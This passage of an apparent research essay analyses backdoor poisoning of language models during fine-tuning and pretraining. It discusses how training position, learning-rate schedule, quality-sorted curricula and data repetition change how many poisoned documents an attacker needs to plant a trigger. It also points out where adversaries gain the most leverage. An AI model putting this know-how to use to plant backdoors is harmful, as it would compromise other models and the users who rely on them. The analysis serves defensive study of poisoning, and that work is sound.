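With only 20 poisoned examples, the order of the results reversed. The poisoning worked when the examples came at the start of fine-tuning but not when they came at the end, even though no clean training followed the late examples to erase their effect.

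Souly and colleagues infer that the harmless fine-tuning must make the backdoor harder to learn without completely removing one the model has already learned. This inference is supported by the fact that late attacks needed fewer poisoned examples after a run with 1,000 examples than after one with 10,000. They say they have no good explanation for this, and call for more work on how the effect of poison depends on what the model learned before it.

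Momentum may partly explain the effect of timing if the optimiser was a type of Adam. With the usual settings, it would apply only about 10% of a new gradient immediately and spread the rest over later steps. Twenty poisoned examples and twenty refusals fill little more than one batch of 32, so if they came at the end of training, most of their gradient would never reach the weights, while earlier in training it would have time to take full effect. But momentum would not explain why late poison became less effective after more clean data, so the clean data probably also changed how easily the model could learn the backdoor.

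The position weights cannot represent such a change. In the quadratic model, clean examples can erase an earlier shift, but they never reduce how far a later example can move the model.

### How the rate changes the number of poisoned examples

Souly and colleagues also tested different constant learning rates for Llama, with poison spread through 10,000 examples. Lower rates required more poisoned examples.

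They measured the effect more precisely by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The backdoor made the model answer in German after a trigger. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for more than 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the service's learning-rate multiplier fell from 16 to 1.

Cutting the learning rate sixteenfold therefore required only 4.5 times as many poisoned examples. If only the total size of the poisoned steps mattered, the number would have risen from 20 to 320. This may be partly because clean examples also erase less of the poison's effect at a lower rate. The details of OpenAI's service are not public, so the experiment can't show whether the schedule contributed.

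The Pythia results suggest a weaker effect. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter model from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000-step training run and trained each on up to ten batches of entirely poisoned text. At the same low learning rate, four batches were enough for all three to learn the backdoor well, even though they had seen very different amounts of clean text.

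When each version used its original learning rate instead, the number of batches needed stayed about the same, although the results at step 35,000 were noisier. Under Pythia's cosine schedule, the three rates were about 87%, 55% and 10% of the peak. A nearly ninefold difference in learning rate thus had little effect on the attack, unlike in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment.

But each Pythia batch contained 1,024 sequences, so four poisoned batches contained about 4,100 poisoned sequences. That may have been enough to hide the effect of the learning rate. The result does show that a model whose learning rate decays to 10% of its peak can still be vulnerable to a concentrated attack near the end of pretraining. The backdoor also faded only slowly when training continued on clean data at these low rates.

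Souly and colleagues' main pretraining experiments spread poisoned documents randomly through the training data, so they provide little evidence about timing. They also test whether an adversary needs to poison a fixed share of the data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the extra clean data. But when the same model trained on half or twice as much text, the number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than their share.

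Doubling the clean data did not halve the influence of 250 documents, although it would have with equal position weights. This is probably because ordinary text, like the clean images in the federated experiments, almost never contains the trigger and so does little to weaken the backdoor. Data that address the behaviour can remove it much faster. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions answered in English reduced the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

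### Useful data at the end of training

Developers often save their best data for late in training. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from the lowest to the highest quality score. With a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a much lower validation loss than random order. Most of that advantage disappeared under cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules.

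The advantage of sorting the data shrank further as Luo and colleagues made the decay longer or the final learning rate lower. With random order, the best final rate was close to zero, but with sorted data it was about a third of the peak. They also recovered the advantage by keeping the rate constant and averaging the last few models.

These changes would preserve the influence of late poison as well as late good data. Sorting by quality also gives an adversary some control over position, because a poisoned document with a high quality score would move towards the end, where a designer who follows this advice keeps the learning rate high. Luo and colleagues suggest that sorting could also help, since the model may forget harmful documents that slip past the filters if their low scores place them early. That would help against poison only if the poisoned documents receive low scores.

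*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that the best time to introduce higher-quality data depends on the learning-rate schedule. In over 250 runs, models already trained on web text continued training on a mixture of web text and a fixed amount of higher-quality data, mostly mathematics. Saving all the higher-quality data for the end worked best at a constant learning rate, but mixing it in earlier gave better results when the rate fell throughout this phase.

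The best combination kept the learning rate high after the better data arrived and lowered it only near the end. Across 19 comparisons, the best decay took up the last 10% to 40% of the period containing that data. If poisoning is a concern, data from this period deserves close screening because the schedule is designed to give it a large influence.

Two schedules can differ in this influence even when they produce equally good models on ordinary data. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), cosine and warmup-stable-decay runs ended with nearly the same validation loss. Raising the share of curated data in the last 10% of training then gave the best benchmark score under warmup-stable-decay, but slightly lowered the score under cosine. The result is suggestive at best, because there were only four configurations and the differences were small, but it is a reason not to judge a schedule's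 exposure to late poison by its final loss.

Some developers may stop using decay. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* for holding the learning rate constant after warm-up because the resulting models perform better after fine-tuning. This schedule would make the end of pretraining more vulnerable to poisoning, though later fine-tuning could erase some of the poison's effect.

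### Why poison may not behave like good data

These experiments identify positions where data have a lasting effect, but an adversary's best position may differ from a developer's. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models good data as examples with less random noise in their labels. Good and bad examples have the same correct answer on average, whereas poisoned examples push the model consistently towards a wrong answer.

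In the quadratic model, an example with position weight a contributes noise in proportion to a² but moves the model in proportion to a. At a position with a tenth of the largest weight, replacing a noisy example with a clean one brings 1% of the largest possible benefit, while a poisoned example has 10% of its largest possible effect. An adversary therefore loses proportionally less than a developer does by missing the best position.

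Zhu and colleagues also find that, with a constant learning rate and batch size, low-noise data works best at the end of training. They propose changing the batch size instead of the learning rate, reducing it when the low-noise data arrives and raising it again at the end. Smaller batches mean more steps for the same amount of text. In a test on a model with 15 billion weights, this schedule raised average accuracy by 1.70 points over warmup-stable-decay. Smaller batches also give each example a larger share of its step, so a designer who checks only the learning rate could miss an increase in exposure to poisoning.

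These experiments also used billions of tokens of code and mathematics, while an adversary might insert a few hundred documents. Good data also overlap with the rest of the training text, so later batches can reinforce or overwrite what the model learned from them. Later batches do little to reinforce or overwrite a trigger that appears nowhere else.

Good data is scarce, so developers often repeat it, which means a document can appear at several points in training. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, varied the number of repetitions from one to seven while keeping the total amount of training text fixed for each model size. About five repetitions gave the lowest loss for mathematics, and fewer were best for code, Wikipedia and medical text. Larger models generally benefited from slightly more repetition when their training text grew in proportion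 to their size.

In the quadratic model, a repeated example's influence is the sum of its weights at every position where it appears. If a developer trains on a mathematics collection five times, 50 poisoned documents in it produce 250 exposures. Li and colleagues did not study poisoning, and a model may learn a backdoor less effectively from repeated copies than from 250 different documents. But if the copies are far apart, the model will see some of them while the learning rate is still high, so a low rate at the end of training gives little protection against them.
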